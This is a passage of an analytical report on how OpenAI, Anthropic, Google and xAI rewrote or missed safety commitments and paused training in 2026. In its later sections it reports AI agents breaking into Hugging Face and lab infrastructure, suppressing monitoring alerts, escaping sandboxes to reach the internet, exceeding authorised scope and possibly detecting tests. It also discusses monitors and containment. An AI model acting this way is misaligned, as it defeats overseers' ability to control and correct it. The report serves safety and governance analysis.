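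On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models now offered similar warmth, but did not give safety as a reason. A petition against the removal collected more than 20,000 signatures, and the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users built their own imitations.

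GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT is weak evidence about OpenAI's priorities either way. The company accepted the anger of its most devoted customers, but they were few by then, and it had already withdrawn the popular model once and brought it back. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API.

### Flattery in newer models

GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o in safety tests in late 2025. Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group, and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two that October. GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to each condition. But it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation, where OpenAI had admitted its safeguards were weakest. The MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI also found GPT-5 much better in simulated crises, though the model still responded poorly to users who felt addicted to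 chatbots.

The same month, OpenAI reported that changes to GPT-5 had cut the rate of replies that broke its mental health guidelines by 65%. That is a relative reduction, so it doesn't show how many such replies remain, and OpenAI wrote the guidelines itself.

These results all concern how chatbots treat people in distress, which overlaps with flattery but is not the same thing. A chatbot could respond well to a suicidal user and still praise bad business plans. To measure flattery directly, a tester can ask a model the same question with and without the user's opinion attached, and count how often the answer shifts toward that opinion. The results for GPT-5 also may not hold for its successors. OpenAI says that feedback from people who missed GPT-4o "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users can now turn up the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm.

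## Safety commitments rewritten or missed at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI

Since 2023, frontier labs have published promises about what they will do before they train or release a dangerous model. OpenAI and Anthropic later rewrote theirs to account for less careful rivals, while Google and xAI each released a leading model before publishing a report on its safety. The promises were mostly voluntary, so the labs could change them, although some governments now require labs to publish a safety framework.

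### OpenAI's framework before and after April 2025

OpenAI issued the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, describes limits on development and release based on a model's risk level, which could be low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower with its safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it scored high or lower.

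In April 2025, OpenAI kept only the top two risk levels, saying that low and medium had played no part in its work. It also changed the test for release. Under the old rule, staff repeated the capability tests on the model with its safeguards switched on and checked whether the score had dropped. OpenAI now calls that approach flawed. The criticism has some merit, because a model that refuses every dangerous question in a test still has the knowledge, and someone may find a way around the refusals. Under the new rule, staff examine each safeguard separately, and OpenAI may release a High model once the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This is a better test, but reviewers must now rely on judgement, with no fixed score that a model must stay below.

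OpenAI also moved persuasion from the framework to its usage rules and Model Spec, and gave safety drills a lower priority in favour of continuous adversarial testing. It said it was using automated tests more partly because it could now build and release better models "more often than ever".

### The Safety Advisory Group's limited power

The Safety Advisory Group reviews every release the framework covers, but OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a designee) controls the group. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. Leadership can also reject the group's advice or decide without it, and OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster". OpenAI also asks the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

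This arrangement makes one person clearly accountable for each release and prevents a divided committee from stalling the company. But the person who answers for OpenAI's growth also chooses the reviewers and can overrule them, and critics of internal review worry about this kind of dependence.

OpenAI's board can reverse the chief executive's decision or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports from management. The 2025 framework omits OpenAI's 2023 promise to send the advisory group's reports to the directors and management at the same time. It instead gives the committee "visibility into processes" and the right to ask for more, which helps only if directors know what to ask about.

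OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review at each stage from training to release and says the company's conclusions "may be reviewed with" the advisory group. Read strictly, that is weaker than a review of every covered release. But the wording may just be loose, because the post also covers early research, where the framework never required the group to review everything.

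### The adjustment clause

The 2025 framework lets OpenAI require weaker safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust its own safeguards in that capability area, but only if it

- judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
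- publicly acknowledges the adjustment, and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back up that claim.

OpenAI's 2025 post *Our updated Preparedness Framework* presents the clause as a response to changes among the leading labs. This reasoning works reasonably well for misuse, because OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing criminals if they can already get the same help from a rival's unguarded model.

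The last condition is weaker than it sounds. Suppose OpenAI blocks 99% of attackers' requests and a careless rival blocks 10%. OpenAI could drop to 60% and still be far more protective than the rival. The strength of the clause therefore depends almost entirely on the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI judges for itself, and it has set no figure for a "meaningful" increase. The clause also doesn't distinguish misuse from a model acting against its makers' wishes, though a rival's carelessness is no reason to think OpenAI's own model is less likely to break out of a test environment.

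OpenAI would also find it hard to invoke the clause honestly. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI acknowledged, in an essay it published in November 2026, that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. Without that knowledge, it cannot rigorously confirm that a rival lacks them. The requirement to announce any adjustment is probably the most useful condition, because it would let customers and regulators object.

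### The first model at Critical

In April 2025 OpenAI had no model at the Critical level and expected to update its framework again before it had one. It had not done so by 7 August 2026, when it concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, might have Critical abilities in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed a broader approach than its current framework and promised to revise it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating under the existing framework.

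This was a missed expectation rather than a broken promise. The framework sets out detailed safeguards for High models but not for Critical ones, so OpenAI had to write the Critical standard when it already had a model that needed one. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the framework as a commitment to pause development at the Critical threshold. OpenAI paused some training that summer but let work on Astra continue where that work met new security rules. This followed the instruction to "halt further development" until a Critical standard exists only if those rules count as such a standard, and OpenAI also decided whether they did.

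OpenAI's new rules were demanding, and it is hard to describe them as a quiet lowering of standards. They required stronger isolation for any job that ran code written by a model, and automated monitoring whenever Astra used tools. Staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a serious breach was false. The company estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

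Since then OpenAI's practice has gone beyond its written policy. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this, and called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Managers can drop an uncodified practice without publishing a revised policy, so outsiders would have trouble noticing.

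Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams, as part of streamlining before a stock-market listing. The 2023 framework had created that team. OpenAI denies disbanding it and says research leaders for each risk area report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The two accounts largely agree on the arrangement but differ on whether it still amounts to a team. Nobody appears to have lost a job, but specialists in separate teams may miss a danger that spans their fields, such as one combining hacking with biology.

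### Anthropic's original pledge

Anthropic's promise was stricter than OpenAI's. In September 2023 Anthropic made what it later called "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep risks below acceptable levels. It would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

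The policy tied thresholds to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. One threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical degree make a biological or chemical weapon. If tests could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed it.

To comply with the pledge, Anthropic built classifiers that block help with biological weapons and switched on its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, in May 2025. Anthropic (2026), explaining the later rewrite, reports that the company did this alone and at a reasonable cost. Compliance was imperfect, as the gap on contractors' conversations shows, but the company did build a costly safeguard because its own policy required one.

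Anthropic also missed some of the policy's requirements and softened others. In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits to several lapses in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, ran some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and did not design the tests in one area to establish the safety margin it had promised. It judged that none of these lapses posed more than minimal risk. In October 2024 it doubled the interval between full rounds of tests to six months, because the shorter interval had forced staff to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing.

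In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it had models at the level below. On 14 May 2025, the same month it first applied ASL-3, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who steals a model. The company argued that dangerous users were more likely to get around a model's safeguards than to obtain a stolen copy, and that few employees could steal one.

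Each change is defensible, and people do discover a rule's faults by trying to follow it. But a lab that found a rule inconvenient would also relax it just as it started to apply, and readers can't tell from the published explanations which happened here.

### What replaced the pledge

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever others do from a more ambitious list that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The old promise to stop now appears only in an appendix, where it depends on competitors and on the model being "highly capable". Anthropic defines this as being able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

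| Situation when Anthropic has a highly capable model | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is careful | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
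| A close competitor is careless, or the evidence is unclear | No promise to delay |

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a competitor adopts and Anthropic could copy at similar cost, though it does not necessarily promise a delay.

The third row describes the usual situation in a race. Epoch AI found that a leading model typically keeps first place for about seven weeks, so Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence of a lasting lead. It could also seldom prove that all its rivals are careful. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in. In August 2026 it still said that AI had not doubled the pace of its research, so the promises to delay probably did not apply to any of its models yet.

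The two labs' exceptions differ mainly in the burden of proof. OpenAI must keep its safeguards in place unless it can confirm that a rival is careless, so its rule still applies when nobody knows what rivals are doing. Anthropic's promise to delay would not apply in that case, because it requires good evidence that Anthropic is well ahead or that its rivals are careful.

Anthropic says that version 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in April 2026, makes clearer that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate. Any company has that freedom, whereas the old pledge was meant to take the decision away from managers who might be under pressure to carry on.

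### Roadmaps and risk reports

Anthropic has replaced the pledge with more disclosure. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is to keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by employees or models. Anthropic calls the goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and promises to grade its own progress. In April 2026 it said it had met two of them by launching ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to its data-retention policies could improve its safeguards.

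The roadmap is meant to protect work that would otherwise lose out to other priorities. Anthropic concedes that such work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". The company will try not to lower a goal just because it missed it. The public embarrassment of missing a goal can be useful pressure, but Anthropic chooses the goals, and launching a project is much easier than getting results from it.

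The second new document is the risk report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers all of the company's public models and any internal ones that add significant risk, whereas a system card covers one new model. It must include an argument that the benefits justify the dangers. Internal experts write the report and other employees criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, then approve it and pass it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

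If the case for going ahead depends heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves. Anthropic must then also explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors', what the world gains if it continues, and what it has done to press for regulation. The approval requirement is the best protection in the new policy because it puts the argument that managers have most reason to abuse before trustees with no financial stake in the company.

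Outside review is more limited. Anthropic must get an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would consider important. Since version 3.2, the trust can ask for a review in other cases. About once a year, an outside firm also checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

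### Testing Anthropic's reason

Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem: if one developer pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic adds that test results were too ambiguous to show when a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that one company might be unable to reach the highest levels of security alone. It cites a RAND report that calls protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

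A little arithmetic shows when a pause would backfire. Suppose the use of Anthropic's model carries one unit of risk, and the same use of a rival's model carries r units. If Anthropic withdraws its model and a share s of that use moves to the rival, then

change in risk = r × s − 1

If the rival is equally safe, a pause can't increase the risk, even if every customer switches. If the rival is twice as dangerous, a pause increases the risk once more than half of usage moves to it. If it is four times as dangerous, the threshold is a quarter. So Anthropic's argument holds when rivals are close behind, much less careful and ready to serve its customers. For ordinary misuse, all three conditions may sometimes be met.

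This argument is much weaker for dangers inside Anthropic. If a model might sabotage the company's own research or break out of a test, stopping the model removes that danger, and the danger doesn't follow customers to another company. Anthropic may fall behind as a result and lose influence over how others build AI. That loss could matter a great deal, but nobody can measure it, and the estimate comes from Anthropic, which benefits from continuing.

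The length of the pause matters too. The argument is about a developer that drops out of the race, whereas fixing a faulty safeguard might take a few weeks. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI said in its November essay that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and that this had really hurt its competitive position. It still had leading models on sale afterwards. One short pause by a rich company proves little about a year-long one, but it suggests that a lab can stop for a while without losing its lead to a competitor.

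Taken too far, Anthropic's reason would excuse almost anything. Every lab can believe it is more careful than the others, and if each continues for that reason, none will stop, even if all would prefer a general pause. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors partly addresses this by giving them some assurance that Anthropic won't exploit their caution. But a rival with a similar policy would be waiting for proof that Anthropic was being careful.

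Anthropic also made the change early, writing that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" and that it wanted to prepare. It could have kept the pledge and added an exception for a confirmed careless rival, as OpenAI had done ten months before. That would have dealt with the collective action problem and left the pledge in force the rest of the time. The better argument for a full rewrite is that an exception would not have helped if no company could achieve the required security. In that case, the old policy would still have required Anthropic to stop, as the company presumably intended in 2023.

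### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Seoul commitments

Google and xAI made their promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, when they and 14 other companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. All 16 agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. They also promised to tell the public how they were carrying this out, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. The commitments set no deadline for reporting on individual models.

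Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, its name for a system card. Tulsee Doshi, who led the product side of Gemini, said that the release was experimental, that Google had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and a fuller version followed on 28 April.

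Critics said the first card lacked detail and came late. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, called the documentation "meager" and saw a race to the bottom on safety. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined its models.

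Google has a fair defence on the wording, because it promised transparency without setting a date, and that promise is hard to break in three weeks. Its explanation that the model was experimental is less convincing, because the public could use the model from the first day and the label makes no difference to someone seeking dangerous help. The delay meant that nobody outside Google could check its tests while the model was newest, but it doesn't show that Google skipped any.

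In a memo the previous month, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told staff working on Gemini that the final race to AGI was under way and that Google could not keep building "nanny products", The Verge reported. He complained of too many filters and wanted the company to trust its users more. Excessive filters are a real fault, because refusing harmless questions protects nobody. The memo shows competitive pressure at the top of Google, but the reported passages do not concern tests for catastrophic risks or the timing of reports, so they do not link that pressure to the late card.

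### Grok 4

xAI waited longer. It launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a model card on 20 August, 42 days later. That is about as long as a leading model usually keeps first place, so the card came out when many customers would already have been looking at the next model.

Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch of Grok 4 without safety documentation "reckless", and Boaz Barak of OpenAI described xAI's handling of safety as "completely irresponsible". Both worked for xAI's rivals, but anyone could confirm that the documentation was missing. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, answered that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, though the critics also wanted to see the results.

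xAI had been late with its framework too. It published a draft in February 2025, in time for the summit deadline, and promised a final version within three months. It missed that date and released the final version on the same day as Grok 4's card. Customers therefore used xAI's most capable model for six weeks before the company had finished the policy meant to govern it.

Both companies did better with their next major releases. Google published a model card and a separate report on severe risks with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and xAI published a model card with Grok 4.1 the same month. Public criticism may have helped, although the companies also had more practice by then and laws requiring disclosure were coming.

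| Lab | Commitment | Change or lapse | Stated reason | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safeguards for High models before release and for Critical models during development | Since April 2025, may weaken safeguards if a rival releases a comparable system without them | A careless rival raises the risk that exists anyway | In force; OpenAI promised a revision in August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical | Rated Astra Critical before completing the update | Rapid progress called for a broader approach | Stricter practice since August 2026; rules for safety cases still in preparation that September |
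| Anthropic | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Since February 2026, promises to delay only under conditions that depend on rivals | Pausing alone may let the least careful set the pace | Anthropic issued version 3.4 in July 2026 |
| Google | Transparency under the Seoul commitments | Gemini 2.5 Pro card 22 days after release | The release was experimental | Card published with Gemini 3 Pro |
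| xAI | Transparency and a published framework under the Seoul commitments | Grok 4 card 42 days after release; final framework about three months late | No reason given for the delay; an adviser said the tests had been done | Framework final since August 2025; card published with Grok 4.1 |

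## Training pauses and withheld models in 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training its most capable models, kept its largest planned run on hold and withheld a model it had meant to release. Anthropic made smaller pauses. Both companies had record sales during this period. In the third quarter, OpenAI reportedly took in about $10 billion, and Anthropic reported almost $17 billion. Pauses at a time of record sales are some evidence against the view that commercial success simply weakens a lab's checks. However, most of the pauses came after models had taken unauthorised actions, so the labs may have been repairing damage rather than following their own reviews.

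### Models at work inside the labs

The incidents behind the pauses happened during model training and testing, not customer use. By then the labs' staff relied heavily on AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that before June, coding agents in the company's research organisation ran for less time in total than its people worked. By mid-August the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges developers, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. One researcher in ten used more than $7,000 a day.

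Running time is a poor measure of useful work, because an agent can spend hours on an approach that fails. When the agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone still had to intervene in over half of them. But the figures show how much a model could affect before any customer used it.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff use both Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 "heavily". Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates exploratory models it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of them. Model 2 is therefore not an example of a product withheld for safety reasons.

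A review just before release comes too late for internal use. An agent inside a lab may have access to the company's code and research systems and may be able to interfere with the software that monitors it. According to the California attorney general, OpenAI reported in October that its internally deployed agents could suppress monitoring alerts (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

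Models being tested at several labs also reached outside systems without authorisation. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation in July. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

### OpenAI's pauses in July and August

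On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training. It also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume.

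OpenAI also stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It announced the pause on 18 August but later said it had come directly after the July incident, so the public probably learned of it only when it was over. Engineers used the time to harden the research systems, attack them in search of weaknesses and extend the monitoring. Some training continued, but between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power in RL experiments with Astra-class models went to runs meant to test the new protections. Fortune reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety.

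OpenAI imposed a second set of limits on 7 August, when it concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused only the internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. The company made this decision itself. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. Axios wrote that this might be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

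OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer than the two weeks. In the meantime, its researchers trained and tested models on a smaller scale to see how they behaved, whether the safeguards worked and whether there was enough evidence of alignment to go ahead. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, once its new safety and security requirements were in place. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

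The announcements of the hold and the restart don't include any test result that the smaller runs had to achieve. OpenAI did publish test results on 1 September, as part of its case for releasing Astra. One came from a test built on the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which the July incident began. Testers removed each model's usual safeguards, gave it the tasks, and watched whether it tried to get at the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

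The improvement is striking, but tests can miss rare faults, and a model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested. Six days after launch, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It also clarified how the test related to Astra's training, which matters because a model trained on similar situations should do well on the test.

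### Where the compute went

OpenAI's figures for the week after 7 August show how little a limit on one model may slow a whole lab. The computing power that went to Astra-class models in RL work fell by 59.2%. The amount that went to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply roughly the following split, if total use before the new rules is set at 100:

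| RL compute | Before the new rules | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25 | 10 |
| Other models | 75 | 87 |
| Total | 100 | 98 |

The rules therefore severely restricted Astra, but total RL compute fell by only about 2%. OpenAI reports that researchers found other uses for chips they could no longer use on Astra, and it expects the same to happen whenever a lab introduces new controls.

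Moving chips to weaker models does reduce the risk OpenAI was worried about, because a weaker model is less able to break out of a test environment. OpenAI also moved safety and alignment work into the secure environments first. But experiments on weaker models can produce training methods that later improve the strongest one, so a limit this severe may delay a dangerous model less than expected.

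The July shutdown, by contrast, stopped a service that many projects depended on, and RL training compute fell sharply while teams rebuilt their work around the new restrictions. A lab that wants to slow down as a whole has to limit total compute or the systems that all training uses.

### The September stop

On 20 September, 23 days after the largest run restarted, a model in training got past the new barriers and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's own account of the incident. This pause went further than the summer's, when OpenAI stopped RL training for its next products but let some evaluations continue.

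The September breach reflects badly on the August restart, because within a month the requirements OpenAI had judged sufficient failed to contain a model. OpenAI's response was more encouraging, since it ordered a broader pause than it had after the much larger break-in at Hugging Face, even though it already knew what a pause would cost and had just restarted its biggest run.

IT之家's report does not mention what evidence persuaded OpenAI to resume. According to the report, OpenAI now has a central service that can quickly stop research jobs without relying on each team to build its own controls.

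### Anthropic's smaller pauses

When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said it did not need one because its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require it, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the end of the month, however, Anthropic had disclosed that it had halted cybersecurity evaluations involving outside organisations and paused its riskier RL environments (sets of simulated tasks in which a model practises) for several weeks. Other training could continue, so this was narrower than OpenAI's two-week pause.

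Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic also delayed pretraining a recent model to strengthen security. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. A delay at that point protects against risks that a review before release would miss, such as theft of the model during training. It also pushes back every later step. Anthropic had dropped its pause pledge in February, so its policy probably did not require the delay. The delay is therefore useful but modest evidence that a lab may hold back without a binding rule, since it could have lasted a few days or several months.

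### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A model with this fault might be asked to fix one program and also alter another that it had no permission to change. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

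Weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the first Astra its most aligned model and cited the model's respect for its authorised scope as a reason for releasing it. If the Journal's report is right, the next version was worse at staying within its scope. OpenAI withheld only that version. It was selling a smaller model from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol.

While OpenAI waited, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra on some coding benchmarks. Google also launched Gemini 4 Carbon, which was cheaper than Astra and scored higher on an index that the research firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

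OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, and cut the standard price by 20%. The new model scored 62 on the index, up from about 57 for GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI compares the new model's cost and performance with those of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the models its customers could buy.

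The release of GPT-6.2 Astra shows that a lab can withhold a model without being out of the market for long, but not that OpenAI fixed the fault. GPT-6.2 Astra may have passed because its training was better, or because the reviewers were more willing to approve a model after two rivals had overtaken the company. Comparing the scores of GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same test of authorised scope would help to settle this, especially if an outside evaluator ran the test.

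OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol Critical in cybersecurity, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). It therefore didn't get past its review by selling a weaker model. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a High rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. In response, OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests.

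In August, the possibility of a Critical rating was enough to interrupt work on Astra. By November, OpenAI was offering two models with that rating to ordinary subscribers on launch day, one at a quarter of the other's price. The company had built safeguards for such models in the meantime, so the threshold may have worked as intended. But a lab whose standards were slipping would also come to treat an alarming rating as routine, as NASA did with damage to its seals. The difference depends on whether the safeguards work, which the rating doesn't measure.

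### OpenAI's review stages since November

The day after the launch, OpenAI described how it now reviews models. Each model goes through three stages and needs a safety review before moving to the next.

| Stage | Use of the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Practical work by OpenAI's staff | Alignment, limits built into the surrounding software, and monitoring |
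| External deployment | Wider use by people and organisations | The same layers as inside the company |

The protections differ by stage because OpenAI knows least about a model's behaviour during training. The company assumes that a model in training might misbehave and tries to limit the harm it can do. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the research systems or communicate with agents they should not be able to reach. Once staff start using a model, it may get access to the internet, the company's code and its internal messages, so safety depends less on isolation and more on the model not misusing its access.

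This improves on the 2025 framework, under which most models had to meet requirements only before launch. A review before internal use addresses the kind of danger that caused the summer's incidents, but it would not have been enough in July, because the models were still being tested and had not reached that stage.

A monitor can catch misbehaviour only if there are signs of it, so OpenAI also measures "monitorability", or how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is easier to catch than one that cheats without mentioning it.

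OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines that the company published on 29 September for safety in RL training:

- To improve alignment, developers should clean up training tasks that reward cheating. They should also track whether a model recognises that it is under test, and set a level at which this blocks further progress.
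- To contain a model, they should keep attacking their own sandboxes and store records of its activity where nobody can alter them.
- To monitor it, they should watch for misbehaviour live, alert someone on call and automatically pause a run before it causes harm.

Another recommendation is to hide a model's written reasoning from the automated graders that score its work. Monitors check that reasoning for signs of trouble. If graders could penalize a model for writing down a bad plan, training might teach it to carry out the plan without writing it down.

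These guidelines apply only to RL training, not to internal or external deployment. By November, OpenAI was requiring a review at each of the three stages and describing safety cases as part of its process. It says the new requirements have slowed its releases. The company still writes its own safety cases and decides whether they are good enough, but it has agreed to let METR assess alignment and monitoring in its largest RL run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

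### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote in August that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's alignment work, told reporters the same month that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast. OpenAI later said that the September stop had hurt its competitive position.

OpenAI puts the ongoing compute needed for monitoring at 20% of the compute used by the work being monitored. If that work uses 100 chips, monitoring needs another 20, or one-sixth of the total. eWeek overstates this by describing it as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster. Monitoring would take a much smaller share of the whole company's compute if a lot of its work needs no monitoring. OpenAI said it would not pass the cost directly to customers.

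If GPT-6.1 Astra would have added 5% to sales, withholding it cost OpenAI about $90 million to $260 million in sales, or at most 3% of a quarter's revenue. This estimate uses the same method as the earlier one for a four-week delay. At $10 billion a quarter, OpenAI takes in about $770 million a week, so a 5% increase would have been worth about $38 million a week. Customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks for GPT-6.2 Astra, depending on when in October OpenAI would have launched GPT-6.1. The estimate leaves out customers who moved to Anthropic or Google and stayed there.

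By this estimate, OpenAI gave up a noticeable but not ruinous amount, and moving chips from Astra to other models reduced the cost further. The pauses therefore show that a rich lab will accept a moderate loss for safety, which some critics doubted, but not what it would do if a fault took a year to fix.

Investors had reason to care about pauses because OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list their shares. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes the companies as trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were not too dangerous. A visible pause might worry investors who want growth, or reassure those who fear a lawsuit or a new law after an accident.

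The little evidence on investors' reactions is mixed, and it concerns warnings about AI rather than any pause. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) cites a report by The Information that some of Anthropic's investors wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tone down his warnings. Another investor told Axios that the warnings were credible and that it was unclear who else in the industry would speak so candidly.

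Anthropic's shares fell below their offering price for the first time in early trading on 24 November, five days after their market debut. Axios published a report on employees' safety fears the same day, but IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* mentions the fall separately and gives no cause. New shares often swing widely, so one morning's price is poor evidence of what investors think about safety.

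### Internal checks or public incidents

OpenAI told reporters on 18 August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune, although the break-in there had underlined the urgency. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company presented the safeguards as part of a broader tightening of standards as models became more capable.

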